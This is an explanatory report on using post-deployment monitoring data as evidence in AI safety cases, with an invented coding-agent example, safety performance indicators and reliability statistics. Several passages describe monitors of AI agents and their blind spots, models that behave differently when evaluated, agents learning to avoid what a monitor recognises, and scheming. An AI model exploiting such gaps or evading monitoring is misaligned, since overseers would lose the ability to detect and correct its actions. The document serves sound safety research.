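# Using post-deployment monitoring data as evidence in AI safety cases

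## What a safety case claims and what monitoring records

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and self-driving cars write them, usually before a major decision such as whether to build, buy, license or release a system. Since 2024, researchers, governments and some AI companies have worked on safety cases for the most capable AI models. Once a system is on the market, its developer gathers monitoring data: usage logs, the results of automatic checks, incident reports, user reports and field studies. Anyone using these data in a safety case has to know which of its claims the data bear on and what the data leave out.

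### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as a limit on how often a given failure occurs. The evidence is the material offered to support the claim, such as test results, design records and logs. The argument is the explanation of why that evidence is enough. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) also lists scope, the conditions under which the argument holds, as a separate component. In practice, scope can be included in the wording of the claim.

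A test report provides evidence but lacks most of the other parts of a safety case. In *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2017) gives an example in which the top claim is that a system is correct. Test results alone do not establish that claim. The developer also needs a description of how the testers chose their tests and how much of the system those tests covered, which together with the results supports a subclaim that the testing was adequate. Version records are needed too, to show that the software tested is the software that shipped. Buhl and colleagues add that the argument starts from the presumption that the system is unsafe, and that it must be about an outcome. A developer who has run every state-of-the-art test has followed a good process but must still give a reason to think the risk is acceptable.

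Rushby splits the argument into two kinds of step. At the bottom, where evidence supports a subclaim, an assessor weighs the evidence by probability and accepts the subclaim once the weight passes some threshold. Above that level, subclaims combine deductively, so if all of them are true, the parent claim must be true. This confines doubt to the steps where an assessor can weigh it. Monitoring data also enter at the bottom, so a million clean sessions can strengthen the subclaim they support but not one that nobody thought to include.

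### From nuclear plants to AI companies

The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Developers in energy, petrochemicals and transport had traditionally assured safety by following design rules for the product. After accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that these rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system, and the safety case developed as the alternative. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, and that some critics think they give false assurance, though most practitioners consider them effective.

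The first proposals for safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) came in 2024. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorted the possible arguments into four categories, beginning with total inability, the argument that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) thought at the time that inability arguments were enough to address severe risks from existing models, such as losing control of an AI. It also thought that nobody could yet write a full safety case for much stronger models, so it planned to publish sketches. By then, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each included some form of safety case in their plans for more capable models.

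An inability argument can rely almost entirely on tests before release. For more dangerous systems, Buhl and colleagues expected developers to argue instead that safeguards work, or that the model will not use the capabilities it has. Those claims are about behaviour in use, which is one reason monitoring data matter more now than in 2024.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from the older safety engineering tradition, think this literature adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the practice. In their field, a safety case runs from the start of development to decommissioning, whereas the AI versions centre on the decision to deploy. They give the example of aircraft engines, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The criticism is fair, and it also applies to relying too heavily on monitoring,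 because a good operating record is a kind of long test and does not replace reasons for expecting the system to behave safely.

OpenAI shows most clearly how far companies have come. On 28 September 2026 it published guidelines for training runs rather than released products. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says it is hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed. 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report on the guidelines, says OpenAI wants a second person to write a dissent report that looks for flaws in each case, and wants tamper-proof records of what its agents do in training, evaluation and internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, covers everything from training to public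 release and lists monitoring among the safeguards.

### The running example, and the gap that testing leaves

Take an invented case. A company sells a coding agent, an AI system that reads a customer's code, edits it and runs commands. A session is one task from the customer's first instruction to the agent's last action. A serious unauthorised action is one that the customer did not permit and that does real damage or could easily have done so: deleting a production database, say, or using a password the agent happened to find. The developer's argument looks like this:

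- **Claim:** fewer than 1 session in 100,000 contains a serious unauthorised action.
  - **Evidence:** results of tests before release and, later, the operating record.
  - **Assumption 1, users:** the customers are professional programmers working on their own code.
  - **Assumption 2, reach:** the agent can touch only the project folder and a test server.
  - **Assumption 3, monitor:** an automatic monitor reads every command and catches nearly all serious unauthorised actions.

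Each assumption is itself a claim that could be false. The example is more modest than the sample objective that Buhl and colleagues sketch, under which a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million or more of an event with at least 1,000 deaths would be unacceptable. The advantage of the example is that its failures can be counted.

Suppose the developer runs 5,000 test sessions before release and sees no serious unauthorised action. The probability of that result would be about 95 per cent if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, and about 61 per cent if it were 1 in 10,000. The tests therefore barely distinguish an agent at the limit from one at ten times the limit. After release, at 20,000 sessions a day, customers will pass 100,000 sessions within a week.

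More tests would narrow that gap in numbers, but they would not make the test sessions resemble real ones. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a March 2026 report from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives several reasons: developers mostly test in controlled environments, a model may respond differently to the same input on different occasions, and real users and connected software produce combinations no tester tried. Some models can also tell when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. This last problem is the most troublesome for the coding agent, because running more of the same tests would repeat the error.

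Aviation faces a similar shortage of evidence. Rushby estimates that an aircraft type makes perhaps 1,000 test flights before certification, compared with 100 million to a billion flights over its life. In his account, certification works anyway because regulators initially need confidence only in the first six months or so, when few aircraft are flying. The record from those months then supports the next six months with a larger fleet, and so on. This approach requires a small initial deployment, so a developer who opens an agent to every customer on the first day cannot rely on it. Certification also benefits from the US aviation regulator's requirement that aircraft systems be deterministic, which language models usually are not.

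### What monitoring records and what it leaves out

The CAISI report is also numbered NIST AI 800-4, because CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Rao and colleagues define monitoring as any measurement, continuous or not, made after a system is at least partly in operation. The definition covers only the system and the components it directly interacts with, so it excludes surveys of how many firms have adopted AI.

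The report draws on workshops and a literature review. CAISI held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff, one for outside experts and a larger one for members of a NIST consortium. The report gives the total attendance as over 250, though the three figures it lists (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. The literature review grew from 23 papers to 87. The workshops weren't recorded, so two reviewers used notes to sort participants' statements into six categories of monitoring. The report therefore gives a good picture of what practitioners worry about, but it doesn't measure how well any monitoring method performs.

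| Category in NIST AI 800-4 | What it asks | What it might look at in the coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Whether the agent strays from instructions more often after an update |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Whether every server delivers its session logs |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and its output good? | Whether customers read the commands they approve |
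| Security | Does it withstand attack and misuse? | Whether text hidden in a code library can redirect the agent |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, rules and policies? | Whether customers keep to the terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether many firms end up with the same weakness in their code |

The claim about the coding agent draws mainly on functionality and security monitoring. Operational monitoring also matters, because when a server drops its logs, sessions are lost from the record, perhaps including the ones where something went wrong. For a safety case, it helps to sort the data by source as well, because each source misses different things.

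Field data are records of ordinary use, including usage logs, user reports and field studies. For the coding agent, they show how many sessions took place, which customers ran them and which tools the agent called. They are the only source of data on exposure, the amount of use over which failures are counted. They mostly don't show whether the agent's output was right. Rao and colleagues found that reliable labels of right and wrong output are often late, expensive or never available. Logs also don't establish what a user intended, and they miss staff who use personal accounts for work tasks. Asking users is of limited help, since workshop participants expected most people to ignore pop-up surveys and the unhappy ones to answer.

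An incident log covers far fewer events in much more detail. An entry might record that the agent deleted a customer's backup, which instruction preceded it, and who noticed. An event enters the log only if somebody notices it, recognises it as an incident and has a reason to report it. Participants at the CAISI workshops said that incentives to report are weak and that incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage. Public databases of AI incidents also each apply their own criteria. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never appear as an incident. Because the log contains no uneventful sessions, it is not enough by itself to calculate an incident rate.

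A runtime check is an automatic test that runs while the system operates and may log, block or stop what it finds. It can cover every session, which human reviewers cannot, but it detects only what its developers specified. A check that searches for deletion commands will miss an agent that overwrites files with zeros instead. Rushby distinguishes failures of omission, where a monitor doesn't raise an alarm when it should, from failures of commission, where it raises one without cause. False alarms waste time and customers complain about them, while omissions make the record look cleaner than it should. An AI system that behaves differently when it detects monitoring would cause more omissions.

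To estimate how often the coding agent fails, the developer takes exposure from the field data and a count of failures from the incident log and the runtime checks. The developer then corrects the count for the detection rate, which is the share of real failures that the monitoring catches. Of these three numbers, the detection rate is the least likely to be recorded in a log.

### Supporting, updating and defeating a claim

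Data support a claim when the argument uses them as evidence for it. Before release, the second assumption about the coding agent, that it can access only the project folder and a test server, rested on a design document. Access logs from the first month show no session in which the agent reached anything else, so the assumption now has evidence from use to support it.

Updating means revising the probability of a claim in light of evidence. Rushby recommends asking how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false, since people find those questions easier than judging the claim's probability directly. Suppose an assessor thinks the agent's failure rate is equally likely to be 1 in 200,000 sessions, which satisfies the claim, or 1 in 20,000, which violates it. Then 50,000 sessions pass without a recorded failure. The probability of this result is about 78 per cent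 at the lower rate and 8 per cent at the higher one, so the assessor's confidence in the claim rises from 50 to about 90 per cent. Real assessors have to consider more than two possible rates and defend their starting odds. The calculation also assumes that the monitor missed no failures.

A defeater is a fact or doubt that, unless rebutted, removes the support for a claim or shows the claim to be false. One can be found without any failure occurring. A developer can also set in advance a measured value, known as a safety performance indicator, at which the claim no longer holds. Suppose an engineer discovers that the monitor never read commands the agent ran inside containers, the isolated environments where programmers often test code, and that 40 per cent of sessions took place there. No customer has complained and the log is as clean as before. But the third assumption is false, and the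 developer has only 30,000 properly monitored sessions. The same calculation now gives about 79 per cent instead of 90, and even that figure is valid only if the agent behaves no worse inside containers than outside them, which nobody has checked.

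## Turning each claim into an indicator that use can refute

The engineer discovered by luck that the monitor never read commands inside containers. The developer could have found the gap in the first week by planting mock violations everywhere the agent works and counting how many the monitor caught. With 40 per cent of sessions in containers, the monitor would have caught about 60 in 100 at best. If the developer had decided beforehand that catching fewer than 95 in 100 would defeat the third assumption, there would have been no dispute about how to interpret the result.

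The share of mock violations caught is a safety performance indicator, and the assumption is defeated if that share falls below 95 per cent. Oil and gas producers and chemical manufacturers were the first to use such indicators, according to a report on the website of the JRC, the European Commission's research centre. The most useful definition for a safety case comes from UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products.

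### What UL 4600 counts as an indicator

*A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) describes four parts of an indicator under UL 4600: a metric, such as incidents per million kilometres; evidence for its value; a threshold to compare the value with; and a claim that depends on the result. The evidence must come from measurement, not theory. The indicator supports its claim as long as the value meets the threshold, and if the value stops meeting it, the claim is false. A metric without a threshold or a claim, such as how smoothly a car corners, may still help to manage the product, but it is not a safety performance indicator.

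An indicator can refute a claim but cannot prove it. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, point out that a claim can be false while its indicator still reads true, because the indicator covers only some of the ways the claim could fail. A month without a threshold crossing is therefore weaker evidence for the claim than a crossing is against it.

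A single bad event may not cross the threshold either. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of a given type per 100 million kilometres. If one car has such an incident, it may be the one the budget allows, and only the history of the whole fleet can show whether incidents exceed the budget. Likewise, one deleted database does not refute the claim that fewer than 1 session in 100,000 contains a serious unauthorised action.

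Indicators that count harms are lagging, because they change only after the damage is done. UL 4600 also requires leading indicators, which change earlier. Many of these test an assumption. Koopman's *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics* (2020) gives the example of a car with two computers, either of which can drive it. The designers assume that each computer fails once a year. If one is failing every ten minutes, passengers notice nothing because the other takes over, but both will fail together far sooner than the designers calculated. A count of crashes wouldn't reveal this for a long time, but a count of computer failures would reveal it on the first day.

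*How does aviation industry measure safety performance?* found little empirical evidence on how leading indicators relate to accidents, even though aviation has measured safety for decades. An indicator that tests a stated assumption is better justified than a general proxy, because the reason the assumption matters is already part of the safety argument.

UL, which publishes the standard, wrote the standard's detailed prompts for light road vehicles but expects many of them to apply to other autonomous systems. The definition of an indicator is not specific to vehicles.

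### From a claim to a threshold

The procedure has five steps.

1. State the claim with its unit of exposure, and define the event so that two people would count it alike. The coding agent's claim has a unit, the session, but "serious" and "unauthorised" leave room for dispute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) offers a model. To grade flagged sessions of its own coding agent, the company used one scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of harm, on which deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and another for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. The developer could count every action with actual or likely harm of 7 or more that the customer didn't explicitly request.

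2. List the assumptions. The argument for the coding agent named three, about users, reach and the monitor. Walking through a session turns up a fourth, that customers read the commands they approve. If the list is too long to measure, Jaradat and Punnekkat, in *Using Safety Contracts to Verify Design Assumptions During Runtime*, suggest ranking components by how much the risk would grow if each one failed, and then letting engineers correct the ranking.

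3. Choose a measure for each assumption, with an exposure that suits it. For a safeguard, the right exposure is the number of times somebody or something needed it. A fire door that nobody has had to close has no record, however long it has hung there.

4. Set the threshold and the response before data arrive. Jaradat and Punnekkat work backwards from the highest acceptable probability of an accident to the highest failure rate each component may have. In their example, a driverless factory vehicle, the control system could fail about 8.5 times as often as its designers assumed before the vehicle exceeded its limit. They calculate this for one component at a time, so two components could each stay under their own maximum and together break the limit.

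5. Link each indicator to its place in the argument, in both directions. Whoever sees a crossing can then find the claim it affects, and whoever rewrites the claim can find the indicator that needs changing. UL 4600 also requires developers to record which version of the product the data came from.

### Thresholds for an aircraft that taxis itself

The fourth step is the hardest, because a target for the whole system doesn't specify targets for its parts. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) derives thresholds for the parts from a model of how an accident would happen. Its example is an aircraft that taxis along a runway by itself, using a neural network to estimate its position from optical sensors and a controller to stay near the centreline. The accident to prevent is an overrun, in which the aircraft leaves the side of the runway.

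The model starts with threats, such as a faulty controller or centreline markings that the sensors cannot detect. A threat can lead to a hazard, in this case the aircraft straying too far from the centreline, and the hazard can lead to an overrun. Four barriers act before the aircraft strays: a runtime monitor, a backup controller, redundant equipment, and a switch that disengages the neural network when it is no longer reliable. A fifth, emergency braking, acts afterwards. Each threat has a probability, and each barrier has an integrity, which is the probability that it works. The developer can use these values to calculate the chance of an overrun, and recalculate it when field data change any of them.

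Denney and Pai attach a "safety measurement basis" to this model. It consists of directly observable measures, metrics calculated from those measures, and indicators, which add a threshold and an exposure to a metric. Each indicator links to a threat, a barrier, or some other part of the safety case. They also propose a consistency test, under which every quantity in the argument should have an indicator and the argument should contain the reasoning behind every indicator.

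The target for the whole system is 1 overrun in 1,000,000 taxi operations. Suppose that 10 per cent of operations take place at dusk, in low visibility, on a wet runway with no crosswind. A million operations then include 100,000 in that setting, and the threshold there becomes at most 1 overrun in 100,000, which uses the whole system's allowance. A developer who did the same for ten settings of this size could meet every threshold and still have ten overruns in a million operations, so the allowances for all the settings have to add up to the total.

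Overruns are too rare to give early warning, so the barriers need indicators too. In 32 flight tests, the switch that disengages the neural network failed 8 times, so its estimated integrity is 75 per cent. Denney and Pai set its threshold at 2 failures in 10 operations. A switch that still worked 75 per cent of the time would exceed that threshold by chance in nearly half of all batches of ten. They also treat every operation as a trial of the switch, although it is needed only when the neural network goes wrong.

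### Practical drift

After release, in the same example, the operator wants to move more aircraft along the runway, so it lets the neural network stay in charge through larger deviations than the safety case allowed. By the original definition of failure, the switch now fails in 4 out of 10 operations. With the field data included, the estimated chance of an overrun rises from a baseline of 1.6 in 100,000 to 2.4 in 100,000, and the accident stays in the same "low" risk category. When the operator then lets the aircraft stray further from the centreline and brake later, the estimate rises to 24 in 100,000, fifteen times the baseline, although nobody has seen an overrun.

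This is practical drift. People loosen safeguards step by step, usually to get better service from the system, and each uneventful week makes the last step look harmless. Denney and Pai's remedy is to keep the metric as first defined when the safeguard changes. If the operator had redefined a failure to match the looser setting, the 4 failures might have disappeared from the count without any change in the risk. They also suggest plotting the ratio of current to approved risk over time and treating a rising trend as an indicator in itself. Their numbers illustrate the method and are not evidence about a real aircraft. The baseline of 1.6 in 100,000 already exceeds the threshold of 1 in 100,000 that the paper derives for the same setting.

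Something similar happens with coding agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without approving its actions in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users, which the company interprets as a change in how people supervise the agent, not a loss of oversight. But an interruption shows only that someone was watching. In a later experiment on whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic had a vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous one. The testers rejected it 13.6 per cent of the time, with the rate falling from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per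 cent after 50 or more prompts.

The testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check. Still, software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when short of time. An argument that treats customers' review as fully effective is probably relying on a safeguard that weakens during the working day.

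### Five indicators for the coding agent

Applied to the coding agent, the procedure might give the following indicators. The thresholds are invented.

| Claim or assumption | Measure and exposure | Threshold | Response to a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1 session in 100,000 contains a serious unauthorised action | Confirmed cases, corrected for the detection rate, per 600,000 sessions | At most 6 | Withdraw the claim and stop adding customers |
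| Users are professional programmers working on their own code | Share of 1,000 sampled sessions a month that don't fit | At most 5 per cent | Recalculate the record for each group of users |
| The agent can touch only the project folder and a test server | Sessions in which file or network logs show it reaching anything else | None | Close the route and withdraw the assumption |
| The monitor catches nearly all serious unauthorised actions | Share of 200 planted violations a month that it catches, in every environment the agent uses | At least 95 per cent | Correct past counts and repair the monitor |
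| Customers read the commands they approve | Share of 500 planted dangerous prompts a month that they reject | At least 50 per cent | Give customers' review no credit in the argument |

Only the first row counts harms. The other four can fail in a month when no customer loses anything.

At 20,000 sessions a day, 600,000 sessions take 30 days, and an agent exactly at the limit would average 6 failures in that time. An agent at half the limit would cross the first threshold in about 3 per cent of such periods, and an agent at twice the limit in about 95 per cent. The developer can accept those odds or choose others, but has to decide before the first period ends. It also has to fix how often it will check, because checking the running total every day would produce more false alarms.

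The third row needs less statistical analysis because a single event refutes the assumption. However, its indicator misses unwanted actions inside the allowed workspace. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within that workspace but did more than they were asked. If an agent deleted the wrong files in the project folder, only the first row's indicator would record it.

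For the monitor, the share of planted violations caught is a better indicator than the share of sessions with a block, though the block share is easier to get. Anthropic reports that about 10 per cent of sessions at one customer, Gusto, included a block, and calls this evidence that the check is "doing real work". The block share would be a bad indicator in a safety case because, if it fell to 5 per cent, the agent might have improved or the monitor might have stopped detecting half of what it used to detect, and no threshold can separate the two. A fall in the share of planted violations caught would mean that the monitor had got worse. In the experiment with paid testers, Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, which is far better than the testers did but still below the 95 per cent threshold in the table. Real violations may also be harder to spot than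 planted ones.

### Arguing that the indicators are enough

A set of indicators is itself a safeguard, so someone has to argue that it works. Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, published an outline of that argument based on UL 4600. Its top claim is that the indicators keep the safety case valid throughout the product's life. Three claims support it:

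- The developer has defined enough indicators. Lagging ones cover every loss, incident and near miss at the level of the whole system, leading ones give warning early enough to act on, and together they cover the important parts of the argument.
- The developer collects crossings reliably and analyses them in time, looking for the root cause of each.
- The developer responds adequately, by changing the safety case, restricting operation or updating the system. For a car, restrictions run from a lower speed to grounding the fleet.

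They then raise eleven challenges to their own argument. The most basic is that no set of indicators can be sufficient for a complex system in an open world. They don't claim to refute this, but they propose eight further indicators that monitor the first set. One is triggered when a loss occurs and no lower-level indicator gave warning, another when the same indicator is crossed again before anyone has finished analysing the last crossing. For the coding agent, a deleted production database in a month when the other four rows all looked healthy would mean that the list of assumptions is incomplete. Ratiu and colleagues had not yet tried the scheme on a real fleet, so for now it is useful as a checklist.

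The yes-or-no rule is also crude for an indicator that produces a new reading every few seconds. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) instead attaches a level of confidence to each claim. Confidence rises slowly while readings stay within the threshold and drops at once when one doesn't. The paper demonstrates this in simulation on software that detects traffic cones. The rule deliberately departs from Bayesian updating to react faster to bad readings, so an assessor can use the result as a warning level but not as the probability that the claim is true.

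### How indicators go wrong

The most common temptation is to set the threshold after seeing the data. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) retell the case of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers had warned that seals in its boosters could fail in the cold. Engineers had documented seal erosion on earlier flights, but each time a shuttle came back safely, the organisation took this as confirmation that the erosion was acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove it unsafe. Barkett and colleagues chose their cases from among disasters, and they accept that such cases can't show how often this kind of drift leads to disaster.

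With the coding agent, changing the definition after seeing the results would look more innocent. If the first period brings 7 confirmed cases, one over the threshold, someone might argue, perhaps correctly, that two of them weren't serious because the customers had backups. The count would then become 5. With a dated record of the definition, the threshold and the response, the developer can still change the definition, but must report 7 for that period and apply the new definition only to later ones.

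Rewards also corrupt measures. If a team's bonus depends on keeping the number of confirmed cases low, the team will confirm fewer cases. If the developer trains the agent to set off fewer alarms, the agent may learn to avoid whatever the monitor recognises, and the log will look the same as it would for a safer agent. Permission systems that learn from past approvals can be misled too, since *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. One defence is to withhold some tests from whoever is trying to improve the score. When Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested Anthropic's automatic check, it kept one set of attacks hidden from Anthropic. After Anthropic strengthened the check using other attacks, the check caught about half of the hidden attacks it had previously missed. This is good evidence that the improvement went beyond the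 examples Anthropic had worked on.

Many indicators in AI safety are not linked to a claim they could refute. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10 per cent linked claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about the system. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) found that most papers on monitoring AI agents describe a local safeguard without connecting it to requirements or to evidence an auditor could use. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) found a similar problem in a published safety case, Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot scheme, meaning pursue hidden aims against its developer. The case included detailed evaluations but did not link them to specific safety requirements or confidence targets.

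*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes a version for AI companies that would close part of this gap. It pairs a threshold for risk, such as a level of capability, with a threshold for how well the safeguards must then work. Both thresholds have to be precise enough to trigger action. One company's framework, assessed in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), promised "rigorous security protocols" for models that reach frontier capabilities but didn't define "rigorous", so no operating record could show that the company had broken that promise.

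## Calculating what a clean operating record supports

The claim about the coding agent contains a number, so the developer can calculate how long a clean record must be to support it. The calculation assumes that every session has the same chance of failure, that the outcomes of sessions are independent, and, as before, that the monitor catches every failure.

### The bound for zero failures

Call the failure rate p and the number of sessions n. One session passes without a failure with probability 1 − p, so all n pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper limit is the rate at which a record this clean would have only a 5 per cent chance of occurring:

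(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. To support a limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer therefore needs about 300,000 clean sessions, or 15 days at 20,000 sessions a day. A record of 100,000 clean sessions would not be enough, because an agent that fails once in 100,000 sessions on average has a 37 per cent chance of getting through that many without a failure. That record would support a limit of only 3 in 100,000.

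The 95 per cent confidence level means that if the true rate were above the limit, a record this clean would turn up at most 5 per cent of the time. It is not the probability that the claim is true, which also depends on what the assessor believed beforehand. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn that people make decisions on both kinds of "confidence" although the two mean very different things.

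If one session fails, the developer has to calculate the probability of seeing at most one failure, which is about e^(−np) × (1 + np). This falls to 5 per cent when np is 4.74, so the upper limit on p becomes 4.74/n. The same method gives the other rows of this table.

| Failures seen | 95 per cent upper limit | Sessions needed to support 1 in 100,000 | Days at 20,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300,000 | 15 |
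| 1 | 4.74/n | 474,000 | 24 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630,000 | 32 |
| 5 | 10.51/n | 1,051,000 | 53 |

The safety performance indicator for this claim allowed at most 6 confirmed cases in 600,000 sessions. Six cases would not refute the claim, but they would put the upper limit on the rate at about 2 in 100,000, twice what the developer claims. The record would support the claim only if it contained at most one case over the same period. Two to six cases would neither support nor refute the claim, and even a good agent would often have that many. An agent that fails at half the permitted rate would have one case or none in only about 20 per cent of such periods.

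The agent therefore has to be much safer than claimed for the developer to have much chance of demonstrating the claim quickly. An agent that fails at half the permitted rate has a 22 per cent chance of completing 300,000 sessions without a failure, and one that fails at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74 per cent chance.

If a developer sees a failure at session 250,000 and restarts the count from zero without changing the agent, the calculation is no longer valid. With a restart after every failure, even an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit would produce a clean run of 300,000 sessions after about 95 days on average. Restarting is more justified if the developer repairs the agent after the failure, but the earlier record then describes an old version.

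### Why operation alone cannot show very high reliability

Supporting a claim of 1 in a billion takes about 3 billion clean sessions. Collecting them would take over eight years at a million sessions a day, and about 410 years at the coding agent's 20,000 a day.

Aviation has long set targets of this size. The best known is fewer than 1 catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. This target isn't extravagant, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, as Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They concluded that nobody could know that complex software had met the target until it had been through a very great deal of operational use.

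Part of their argument is Bayesian, meaning that it starts from a prior (the assessor's beliefs before the data) and updates it. They take an observer who begins in almost complete ignorance of the failure rate and then sees a clean period of length t₀. The probability that the next period, of length t, will also be clean is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If the second period is as long as the first, the probability is one half. After 300,000 clean sessions, this observer puts the chance that the next 300,000 will all be clean at 50 per cent, and the chance that the next 3 million will all be clean at about 9 per cent.

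This is consistent with the 3/n rule, because the same observer would also be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. An agent with a failure rate of 1 in 300,000 is well below that limit but still has a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure in the next 300,000 sessions. A developer who reports 300,000 clean sessions as evidence that the rate is below the limit therefore shouldn't promise customers that the next fortnight will also be free of failures.

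An observer who starts with stronger beliefs can conclude more, but mostly because of those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a system must have a median time to next failure of a million hours, but only a thousand hours of testing are feasible. The observer essentially has to believe in the million hours from the start. A good history with similar products isn't enough either. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began in ignorance expects it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After five safe models, that probability is 86 per cent, assuming the sixth resembles the other five.

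Another approach is to find and fix faults until the software is good enough, then extrapolate from the improvement, but this has diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report tests of a military-style command and control system in which total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures turn up first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them reduces risk less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

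*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, calculates how long it would take to observe failures in a very reliable system. If a system has a 1 in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission, a single copy would run for over a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years. The paper also extrapolates from a debugging experiment in which removing the first few bugs cut one program's failure rate from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent. By the fitted curve, the program would need 23 repairs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

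AI services collect exposure much faster than aircraft because one model can run in many thousands of sessions at once, so a clean record can support stronger claims. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini complain that people credit them with a hard limit of 1 failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands, when they had only shown how much evidence each claim needs. Cheaper computing had since made far longer tests possible. But as the statistics improved, other doubts became more important, such as whether the equipment that judges each result can be trusted. For the coding agent, a billion sessions would be of little use if the monitor were wrong once in a million.

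In 1993 they also advised designing the surroundings so that the software doesn't have to be extremely reliable. British nuclear guidelines at the time let assessors assume no better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software, so designers had to add separate protection. A developer who keeps backups where the agent cannot reach them needs a weaker claim about the agent, which a few weeks of operation can support.

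### What driverless cars have shown since 2016

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the zero-failure bound to self-driving cars. The American road death rate was about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that its rate was no higher. That would take 100 cars driving day and night about 12.5 years. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. Google's test cars had driven 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that it was impossible to demonstrate safety by driving before release.

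This has held up as a statement about testing before release. The companies released the cars in a few cities anyway and accumulated the miles afterwards. Waymo, Google's former car project, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. The total through March was over 220 million (Quartz, 2026), so the fleet was adding roughly 50 million miles a quarter.

These miles are still weak evidence about deaths. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, gives the American rate for 2024 as 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over Waymo's mileage. Showing that the cars are no worse takes 250 million miles with no deaths, or about 395 million with one. Showing that they have half the human rate takes about 500 million with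 none. The national figure also includes motorways and country roads, while most of Waymo's record comes from city streets.

The record is much stronger for serious injuries. Waymo reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers, a difference of 55 crashes. This implies about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. The 95 per cent upper limit for three events is 7.75, which would put Waymo's rate at around 13 per cent of the human one. The claim is therefore well supported within the limits of the benchmark, which covers passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same cities and is weighted towards the areas where Waymo drives most.

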